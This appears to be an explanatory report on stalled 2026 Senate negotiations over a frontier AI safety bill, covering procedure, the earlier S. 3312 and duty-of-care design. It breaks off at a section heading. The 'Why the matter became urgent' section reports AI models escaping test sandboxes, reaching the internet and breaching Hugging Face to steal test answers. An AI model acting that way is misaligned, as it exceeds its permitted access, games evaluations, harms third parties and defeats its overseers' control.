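# The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks on a bipartisan Senate AI safety bill, September 2026

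## What the three senators were negotiating and how a Senate bill advances

In September 2026 three US senators tried to agree on a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to guard against catastrophic risks. They were John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce the bill as early as the following week, but they did not. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and both Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the November election. The senators had not published any text of the bill.

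Most public information about the draft comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters anonymously. By their account, the bill would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. It would let the government test models and block the release of some of them, subject to challenge in court. It would also override some state AI laws.

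The draft concerned frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a Reuters report that named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Legislators differ on which risks they count as catastrophic. Cruz wrote on X that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published her own framework for AI regulation in October. Her examples included loss of control over a model and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaping from secure test environments,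 according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### The negotiators and their powers

The majority leader decides which bills the full Senate takes up, and when. The leader has this power because, by custom, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader first when several senators want to speak, so the leader can always be the first to propose the next item of business. Most bills that leave a committee never reach the Senate floor. A bill that the majority leader is helping to write has a much better chance, and Thune supported the idea in public. "Guardrails there make sense to me," he told reporters about frontier models, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). But a leader can only schedule a vote, not guarantee its result. A day later, Thune was less sure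 that the bill would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

As committee chair, Cruz controlled the earlier stage. A chair chooses which bills the committee considers and can kill a bill by never scheduling it. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Cruz told Politico in June that he wanted a session on AI bills to advance legislation with a real chance of becoming law, and that he would choose the bills after seeing where the parties could agree. He cancelled one session before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

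Klobuchar had no control over the schedule. She could bring Democratic support, which Republicans needed under Senate procedure, but Cantwell led the committee's Democrats as ranking member, the title for a committee's most senior minority-party member. A ranking member usually organises the minority's amendments and votes, so a deal with Klobuchar did not settle how the committee's other Democrats would vote.

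Accounts of Cantwell's part in the talks differ slightly, though both can be true. Roll Call reported in mid-September that she was outside the negotiations but had given feedback in the past, while Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, cited sources who said that she had "weighed in". Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Cantwell had expressed her doubts on X on September 9.

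Cruz's committee was responsible for the bill because it oversees the Commerce Department, which includes the federal government's own AI testers. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's technical standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has not written it into law, so a future administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill by Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that would establish the center in law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. The three negotiators were discussing a stronger bill. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Rozen that it would let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they had taken reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

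### The route from a draft to a law

Drafting a bill has no fixed procedure. Senators and their staff write the text in private and show it to whomever they like, often including the companies and groups it would affect. Gold reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on this draft by September 10. This is how lobbyists knew the terms of a bill that the public could not read.

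A senator then introduces the bill by filing its text, which receives a number and becomes public. The Senate refers the bill to the committee that handles its subject. The three senators had not introduced a bill when their talks stalled.

The committee then holds a markup, a meeting at which its members propose amendments, vote on them, and vote on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Sending it requires only a simple majority. Republicans had that majority on the Commerce Committee and could have approved a bill without any Democratic votes, but Cruz made a markup depend on agreement between the parties. "The question is, do we get bipartisan agreement?" he told Roll Call.

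His condition makes sense given the Senate's rules for floor debate. The rules set no general limit on debate, so opponents can block a final vote by prolonging it, a tactic called the filibuster. To end debate, the Senate has to adopt a motion called cloture, which takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 votes when every seat is full. Once debate ends, a simple majority passes the bill. Neither party held 60 seats in 2026, so even if a bill had cleared the committee on Republican votes alone, Republicans could not have ended debate on it without votes from other senators.

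Cloture also takes time. After senators file the motion, they must wait a day before voting on it, and if it succeeds, up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can force this sequence twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, so one contested bill can occupy the floor for a week or more. Few such weeks remained, because an election was close and members were eager to go home and campaign. John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's deputy, told Roll Call that he did not see the AI discussions leading to a vote, citing the tight timetable and other legislative priorities.

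Unanimous consent is a faster way to pass a bill. The leaders ask whether any senator objects, and if nobody does, the Senate passes the bill without debate or a recorded vote. The Senate handles most of its uncontroversial business this way. A single objection stops the attempt and sends the bill back to the slow route. AI safety legislation was a poor candidate because one dissatisfied senator on either side of the debate could block it. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) and pause AI development, while some Republicans wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself.

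A bill that passes the Senate must also pass the House of Representatives in identical words. If the House changes anything, both chambers must then approve a single text. The Speaker, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, controls the House schedule much as Thune controlled the Senate's, and he said in mid-September that AI companies could police themselves.

The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. On September 14, President Donald Trump said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this to suggest that Trump would not sign new AI rules.

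A bill must complete all of these steps within one two-year Congress. The Congress in which the senators were negotiating ends in early January 2027, and any bill unfinished by then expires, so its supporters must reintroduce it and start over. By September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone. That left the lame duck, the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress, when retiring and defeated members can still vote. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would now have to take place then.

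A lame-duck bill that reaches the president in the last days of December can fail without a formal veto. The president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, and if he does neither, it becomes law. But if Congress adjourns for good before the ten days are up, the unsigned bill fails and Congress has no chance to override the president.

As a result of the election, Democrats are also preparing to take the majority in both chambers in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Thune will then no longer control the Senate floor schedule, and Cruz will no longer chair the committee. Cantwell, who was left out of the talks, is in line to return as chair.

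### Why the matter became urgent

Two events in the summer of 2026 pushed AI safety up the congressional agenda. The first began at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On July 16 the company disclosed that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not know who was behind the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

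Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agent was its own. The company had been testing internally how well its models could hack. The models broke out of the closed test environment, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had weakened their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left out safeguards that its public products carry.

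The basic facts are secure because Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the responsible company, agree on them. OpenAI explained the models' behaviour by saying they were fixated on a narrow testing goal. That is an interested party's interpretation, and the company called its findings preliminary. It also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what the models had done. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

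Anthropic announced at about the same time that its models, too, had left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies paused some of their tests. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

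The second event was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI. On September 8 he announced on X that he was leaving because the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and that executives privately express a fear that they soften for the press. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

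Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but this time senior people who were staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon said he had quit two months before any of his company shares would have become his, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of talking up Anthropic's value. His colleagues' replies are good evidence that people inside the company hold this fear, but his resignation doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

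Coxon's resignation brought more attention and urgency to a bill that was already in progress. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, and credited this to the sources in Semafor's report. But in that report, Gold wrote only that the warnings had jolted some lawmakers into paying attention, and she described the bill as already in the works. Outsiders were commenting on a draft within two days of the resignation, and aides told Roll Call that the bill built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

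The July intrusion had a similar effect on a House bill. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

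### How much the reports can support

Statements the senators made under their own names are the strongest evidence about the draft. They establish that the talks took place, who took part and where they stood at the end of September, but they give little detail about the draft's contents. The most specific commitment comes from Klobuchar, who told Reuters that developers would have to work with government experts "to verify and test models". Cruz's post on X mentioned biological and nuclear threats, which indicates what he cared about, but it doesn't provide a legal definition or show whether the draft covered other dangers.

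Nearly every detailed provision comes from anonymous sources. The first Reuters report, on September 11, drew on four people, according to Stan: two Senate aides, a lobbyist taking part in the talks, and another person with knowledge of them. For the second, three days later, Rozen relied on an aide and a lobbyist for the commerce secretary's powers, and on an aide and a different lobbyist for the limits on state law. These people were in a position to know, but they also had reasons to talk. An aide may want to build momentum for a bill, and a lobbyist may want to alarm a client or test the reaction to a clause. When an aide and a lobbyist describe a provision in the same way, it was probably in some version of the draft, or at least under serious discussion, but it may have changed a week later. Rozen wrote that the senators were still debating the terms and that Reuters could not determine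 what would count as "reasonable" precautions.

The number of articles about the draft makes the claims about any one provision look better sourced than they are. Several outlets repeated the Reuters and Semafor reports without adding sources of their own, and some of the coverage sounded more certain than the original reports. According to the headline on Stan's article, the bill "would let Washington block unsafe models", but the article itself says the extent of the government's power was still under discussion.

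On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition of other organisations urged Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter is first-hand evidence of what these groups wanted. It is not evidence that the draft lacked such standards, because the groups were writing to the whole Senate about AI legislation in general and did not mention the draft.

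The evidence is weakest on why the talks failed. Newsquawk (2026), a news feed for financial traders, reported in one line that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The item cites unnamed sources who spoke to Punchbowl News, and does not identify the disagreements or whose side the sources were on. On the record, Cruz said only that the parties had not yet agreed on the bill.

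## The earlier Thune and Klobuchar bill on which the draft was built

Roll Call's description of the earlier bill, which aides said the draft built on, matches S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, though Roll Call did not name the bill. Thune introduced S. 3312 in November 2023 with Klobuchar and six other senators, and the eight sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. The Commerce Committee replaced the whole text before approving the bill in July 2024, and the provisions below come from that second version.

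### What S. 3312 would have required

S. 3312 classified AI systems by use rather than capability. A "high-impact" system made, or largely took over, decisions about a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance or government services. A "critical-impact" system was involved in collecting biometric data (such as face scans) without consent, running critical infrastructure (such as power or water supply), or criminal justice. Systems in either class also had to pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's rights. Systems used only by the military or the intelligence agencies were exempt.

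The committee's 2024 rewrite broadened the definition of a significant risk. The 2023 text required a risk to be severe, intense, probable and long-lasting, but under the rewrite any one of several such features was enough.

Most of the duties fell on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with one. Developers mainly had to give deployers the information needed to comply, including the system's known or reasonably foreseeable risks. A company that was both developer and deployer had both sets of duties. A general-purpose model, however powerful, belonged to neither class of system unless someone used it, or meant to use it, for one of the listed purposes.

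Under the bill, the deployer of a high-impact system had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before using it and every year after that. The report would cover what the system could do and how the deployer measured and managed its risks, but could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. Deployers that already followed another federal agency's risk management rules counted as compliant.

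Critical-impact systems faced stricter rules. The deployer had to assess the risks at least 30 days before release, and again at least every two years. It had 90 days after finishing each assessment to send a report to the commerce secretary, so a company could complete its assessment 30 days before release and file the report 60 days after release.

The secretary would also issue standards for testing critical-impact systems, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from industry, universities and nonprofit groups. Deployers would certify their own compliance, but could not issue a certificate that they should have known, using reasonable care, was false. The department would have a year to write a certification plan and could not issue standards before submitting it. Standards would normally take effect after another 180 days, so if the department used the full year, nobody would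 have to certify anything until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### Penalties and the power to stop a deployment

For each violation, the secretary could fine a deployer up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. The bill did not specify how to calculate that value, but for a large commercial system it could have far exceeded $300,000. Another clause required the secretary to act against developers of critical-impact systems who broke the rules, but the clause that set the fines covered only deployers.

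The secretary could prohibit a deployment only after finding that the deployer had intentionally violated the act, or a regulation or order made under it. Another clause barred the secretary from stopping a public release on the basis of a risk assessment report or any further information the company supplied about the report. A company could therefore face a ban for deliberately refusing to file a report, but could report a serious risk and still release its system if the system met the standards in force.

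If a system failed a standard, the secretary could order the company to fix it and fine the company if it did too little. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court for an injunction to stop the violation. An injunction did not require proof of intent.

### The 2024 committee vote and Cruz's objections

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 by voice vote on July 31, 2024, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). Democrats held the Senate majority at the time, and Cantwell chaired the committee with Cruz as ranking member. A voice vote does not record how each member voted, so the result does not show how many Republicans supported the bill.

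Cruz had first tried to narrow S. 3312 with an amendment that would have removed high-impact systems from its enforcement provisions and kept only those tied to critical infrastructure and national security. In a video of the meeting published by Forbes, he pointed out that it was the only AI bill on the agenda with mandatory standards and certification. He argued that hospitals, banks and colleges already answered to other regulators, that their customers would pay for another layer of rules, and that the largest companies could bear the costs more easily than smaller competitors.

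Thune opposed the amendment, although he said he shared Cruz's wish to limit the burden on companies. He said the bill already excluded deployers under similar regulation elsewhere and only required the rest to file a report describing how they managed risk. The bill did contain that exclusion, but the reporting duty was stricter than he made it sound. A deployer that failed to report could be fined and, if the failure was intentional, banned from deploying the system. The committee rejected the amendment by voice vote.

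More broadly, Cruz objected that AI companies had exaggerated the danger. "Of course, these existential dangers are all theoretical," he told the committee. He argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs described their products as dangerous to get rules that would protect them from competition, and that such rules would drive innovation to China. Nextgov/FCW's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) quoted him as favoring "incremental and targeted" legislation instead.

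Cruz applied the same argument to federal testing. The committee also approved a bill to write the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, into law. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Cruz called it a "radical" institute run by White House political officials and large technology companies. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that he had filed dozens of amendments before the meeting. One, which no other senator sponsored, would have replaced the institute bill with a ten-year moratorium on the regulations in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

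Thune agreed with Cruz more about Biden's order than about S. 3312. He voted for Cruz's amendment to cancel the order, which failed 14 to 12, and presented his own bill as a better alternative to the order.

Cruz did not oppose every rule on AI. At the same meeting, the committee approved the Take It Down Act, which he had introduced with Klobuchar. Communications Daily (2024) reported that the bill would make it illegal to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Cruz called it "a tailored solution to a real problem". He had earlier called the gravest dangers of AI theoretical, so his readiness in 2026 to work on biological and nuclear threats was a clear change. His preference for a narrow scope may have changed less, since a bill limited to frontier developers and catastrophic risks would not cover the hospitals and banks he had tried to exclude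 in 2024.

### Why the bill went no further

The committee voted just before the August recess in an election year, which made passage very unlikely, according to the law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024). Cruz said he would oppose the committee's AI bills unless their sponsors amended them before they reached the floor, according to the consultancy FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024). Thune publicly asked Schumer, then the majority leader, to hold a vote on S. 3312 as soon as possible.

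Schumer did not do so. Axios reported that he later said he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after winning the November election. This is one party's account. Axios also named Cruz among a few Republicans who had kept AI measures out of must-pass bills. Its examples did not include S. 3312, so the evidence that he blocked that bill is indirect.

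The committee did not formally send S. 3312 to the full Senate until December 18, more than four months after approving it. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, lists no further action after the bill was placed on the Senate calendar that day. The bill expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

### What Cruz and Thune wanted in 2025

Cruz became committee chair in January 2025 and introduced the SANDBOX Act, S. 2750, that September. The bill would let companies apply to have federal regulations modified or waived while they tested AI products or offered them to consumers. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the requests among federal agencies. Waivers could last up to ten years in total, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 2750*.

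A draft of the proposal, described in Nextgov/FCW's *Draft bill from Ted Cruz would establish a federal AI sandbox* (2025), provided for a review of health and safety risks before a company received a waiver. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025), Meta, OpenAI and Amazon would probably be among the companies to benefit. LegisLetter lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee, even though Cruz chaired that committee.

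The bill was part of a wider plan in which Cruz called for a "light-touch regulatory approach", according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Thune similarly said that American leadership in AI required "a light touch" and not "a heavy hand of government", according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, published in mid-2025 during an attempt to suspend state AI laws. But he hoped Congress would legislate on AI at some point, and said it could set basic rules and adjust them later.

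In 2024 Thune called S. 3312, which included compulsory reports, federal standards and fines, a "light-touch approach". But Cruz used the phrase for a plan whose first bill offered exemptions from existing rules. Their agreement on a light touch therefore did little to show which new duties they could both accept in 2026.

### How the reported draft differs from S. 3312

The table compares S. 3312 with September news reports of the draft, including *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

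| | S. 3312, as approved in 2024 | The draft, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal department in charge | Commerce | Commerce |
| Companies covered | Mainly deployers of AI for listed uses | Developers of frontier models |
| Harm addressed | Significant risks to safety, violations of rights | Catastrophic risks |
| Main duty | Report, assess risks, certify compliance | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm |
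| Testing | By companies, to federal standards | With government experts |
| Power to stop a system | After an intentional violation | If the government judges a model unsafe, subject to challenge in court |
| State AI laws | No override | Override of some laws |
| Fines | Up to $300,000 or twice the product's value | No amount made public |

The draft most clearly keeps the Commerce Department's role and the idea that companies should show the government how they manage risk. Under S. 3312, the secretary could ask a company for more information about its risk assessment. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a similar power in the draft to request proof of reasonable steps, but the secretary would use it to check whether the company had met a duty to prevent harm.

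The power to block a model reverses the old bill, S. 3312, which expressly prevented the secretary from stopping a release after reading about its risks. The negotiators would have had to delete or override that clause. The focus on catastrophic risk is also new. Under the old definitions, a model would not have qualified for either class solely because it could help someone build a biological weapon.

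Without a published text, nobody outside the talks can tell how much of the earlier bill's wording remained. The senators may have kept the rules on high-impact systems and added a part on frontier models, or dropped those rules and kept little more than the enforcement provisions. Aides said the draft "builds upon" the earlier legislation, which fits either possibility. The difference matters to companies because the first approach would regulate many ordinary users of AI and the second only a handful of developers.

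### What negotiators gain and lose by reusing a bill

Starting from S. 3312 saved drafting work because the bill already had definitions, deadlines, a procedure for handling violations and protection for trade secrets. Companies and advocacy groups had also had almost three years to study it. The negotiators could approach its former sponsors, and Cruz's earlier objections showed them which provisions he was likely to resist.

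The old bill had expired with the previous Congress, so the draft had to start the Senate process from the beginning. The old bill's sponsors had endorsed letting companies certify themselves, and might not support a bill that let the government block the companies' products.

The earlier bill was also designed for a different problem. To cover frontier developers, the negotiators had to shift the main duties from the users of AI to its makers and define covered models by capability or a similar measure. Other bills already dealt with advanced models directly. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed that large frontier developers publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a testing programme in the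 Energy Department. Starting from either bill would have required less rewriting, but Thune and Klobuchar would have been working from compromises that others had made.

The bill's reputation was another difficulty. Cantwell had praised S. 3312 when she chaired the 2024 meeting, but by September 2026 she opposed a "light-touch" approach, the term Thune had used to recommend the bill. Cruz had resisted it as too heavy-handed. On September 11, Gold reported that the negotiators again disagreed over how far the legislation should go.

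## Defining the covered models, the harms and the duty of care

The draft's reach depended on which models it covered, which harms developers had to prevent, and how much effort would be enough. Most public information about these terms comes from two Reuters articles by Courtney Rozen, published on September 11 and September 14.

### What sources told Reuters

Two Senate aides told Rozen for the September 11 article that the proposal would create a duty of care for AI developers. One aide said that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Rozen also wrote that the bill would apply to the models with the most advanced capabilities, but did not attribute this to a particular source.

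Citing an aide and a lobbyist, Rozen reported on September 14 that the commerce secretary could enforce the bill by requesting proof that developers were taking "reasonable steps to prevent harm" and by sending auditors to test their products.

The two articles describe slightly different duties. A duty to design a product with a certain goal applies mainly before release, while a duty to take reasonable steps can continue as long as people use the product. The September 14 article also refers to "harm" in general, which could include a chatbot's bad medical advice, but this was probably shorthand for catastrophic harm. The headline mentions catastrophe, and Thune told reporters the same day that Congress could "put guardrails around those types of more consequential threats".

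The September 11 headline refers to "known major risks", but nothing Rozen attributes to the aides limits the duty to known risks. If a statute included that limit, a developer could avoid the duty by not looking for dangers.

The first Reuters article named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of leading American companies, and the second named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters was describing the industry rather than listing companies from the draft, so Google's omission is not evidence that the negotiators had dropped it.

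### Which models the bill would cover

A phrase like "the most advanced capabilities" is too vague for a company to determine whether the law applies to its model. Legislators can define the covered models by computing power, capability or company size.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, used computing power to define some of the systems covered by the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page proposal she released in March 2026. One part applies to systems whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act bill sets direction for future US AI regulation* (2026). Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters would be covered if it were trained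 on 20 trillion tokens, which would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but not if it were trained on 15 trillion, which would take about 9 × 10²⁵.

With this method, a developer can do the calculation before training begins, and an official can check it against records of chip use. But the threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If improvements halve the computing needed each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the threshold with the same abilities. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model do more computing each time it answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes the threshold as capturing only the most powerful frontier models, but it may not capture all of them.

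A capability threshold is closer to what Rozen reported and more directly tied to the danger. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, and a developer that tests its model poorly may conclude that it has no duties. The threshold's definition also matters. If the law covers only the most advanced models at the time, it will stop covering a model that can help make a biological weapon once better models appear, even though that model is still as dangerous. A fixed standard, such as the ability to give expert-level help with a weapon, avoids this problem but would cover more and more models as the technology spreads.

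Company size is the easiest of these measures to check. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, combines it with computing power. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold would address Cruz's 2024 complaint that regulation favours large companies over small competitors. It would also exempt small companies with very capable models, including companies that had modified another developer's published model.

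Congress could reduce these problems by letting the Commerce Department revise the threshold. But that would let the department decide which companies had to obey the law, and companies would want limits on that power. Rozen did not report which method the negotiators preferred.

### Which harms developers would have to prevent

Cruz's public description of the bill mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted "government oversight of the greatest risks posed by AI models", which is much broader and doesn't specify those risks. One aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example, but only when explaining which state laws the bill would override, and did not present it as a complete list.

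A list limited to those two threats would not cover the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved a cyberattack and a loss of control but no weapon. Under that list, a developer could meet its duty without doing anything to contain its models. The list would also leave out chemical weapons and attacks on power grids or hospitals.

Other senators had proposed longer lists. In a post on X that Rozen quoted, Cantwell wanted tests of whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help with biological or nuclear weapons. Blackburn's proposal would have the Energy Department study loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

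A short list has practical advantages. Senators can agree on it more easily, and it limits what an official can demand. Specialists also understand how someone makes a pathogen better than how a model might escape human control, so they can design more convincing tests for the first danger. But Congress would have to pass another law to add a danger it had left out, unless it let an agency extend the list.

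Another approach is to define a catastrophe by its size alone, which would cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. A bill that Anthropic proposed would apply only at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. SB 53 uses similar figures but also requires one of several listed causes, which include a model evading its developer's control.

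An official who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to estimate its size in advance. The known damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, but the same abilities used against a hospital network could do much more harm. A damage threshold can therefore help prevent catastrophes only if it covers the harm a model could plausibly cause as well as the harm it has already caused.

The word "products", which appears in both Reuters articles, could leave another gap. If the duty covered only products, it might not apply to a model that a company used internally, such as OpenAI's research prototype in the July intrusion. In their coalition letter to the Senate, ARI and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

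### How a duty of care works in American law

The duty of care comes from negligence law, which judges developed mostly in state courts. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, so a company can cause harm without having been negligent.

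Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of "reasonable care" in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Catastrophic risks are hard to fit into this formula because nobody knows P. Suppose one expert estimates that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is ten lives a year, or $100 million if an official values each life at $10 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $20 million a year would be reasonable. If another expert puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the same safeguard looks excessive. Both experts could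 be competent, and there would be no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

Courts also consider common practice in an industry, but they do not treat it as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer could not defend a weak safeguard simply by showing that its two main competitors had nothing better.

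In a negligence lawsuit, a jury usually decides whether the defendant acted reasonably. Under the reported draft, the commerce secretary would make that judgement first. There are precedents for this, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Federal inspectors can penalise an employer before anyone gets hurt, and courts have not allowed workers to sue under the act.

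The main advantage of official enforcement is that officials can act before anyone is injured. A lawsuit normally follows harm, and the injured person has to show that the defendant caused it. After an engineered epidemic, it could be impossible to prove that the epidemic would not have happened without a particular model, and no company could compensate all the victims. Officials can also demand information that members of the public would not know to ask for.

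An advantage of lawsuits is that injured people can bring them under any administration, whether or not the government is willing to act. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and Trump said in September that existing powers were enough. A secretary who agreed might never ask for proof. On October 7, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

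Congress can use both methods. Neither Reuters article mentions a new right to sue, but even without one, people suing in state court could try to use a breach of the federal duty as evidence of negligence, unless Congress prevented it.

### Blackburn's duty of care

Blackburn's discussion draft uses both methods but applies them to different problems. Her office's summary refers to a duty on "AI developers" in general, but the text is narrower. It would require chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*.

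The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would set minimum safeguards, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). A breach would count as an unfair or deceptive business practice, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. The proposal would separately let the federal government, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers for injuries, including financial loss and psychological anguish.

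The chatbot duty would do little about catastrophic risk because it protects users, and nearly all the victims of a biological weapon made with a chatbot's help would be other people. Blackburn dealt with that danger in the part on advanced systems, which would require developers to join an Energy Department testing programme and give it information on request. Developers that refused to take part would be fined $1 million a day or more, according to Barnes & Thornburg. This information requirement is closer than Blackburn's duty of care to the request for proof in the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft. The main difference is that the three senators were reportedly tying their request to a general duty to act reasonably.

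Blackburn defended a duty of care by comparing AI with other industries. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) says that people who board a plane or buy a coffee pot can rely on the maker's duty to prevent foreseeable harm, and that technology companies are the exception. But these duties can differ greatly. A coffee pot maker mostly has to worry about lawsuits after an accident, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy detailed federal safety rules before an airline can carry passengers. A duty of care for frontier models could resemble either one.

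### An example: proof about a model that might help with a pathogen

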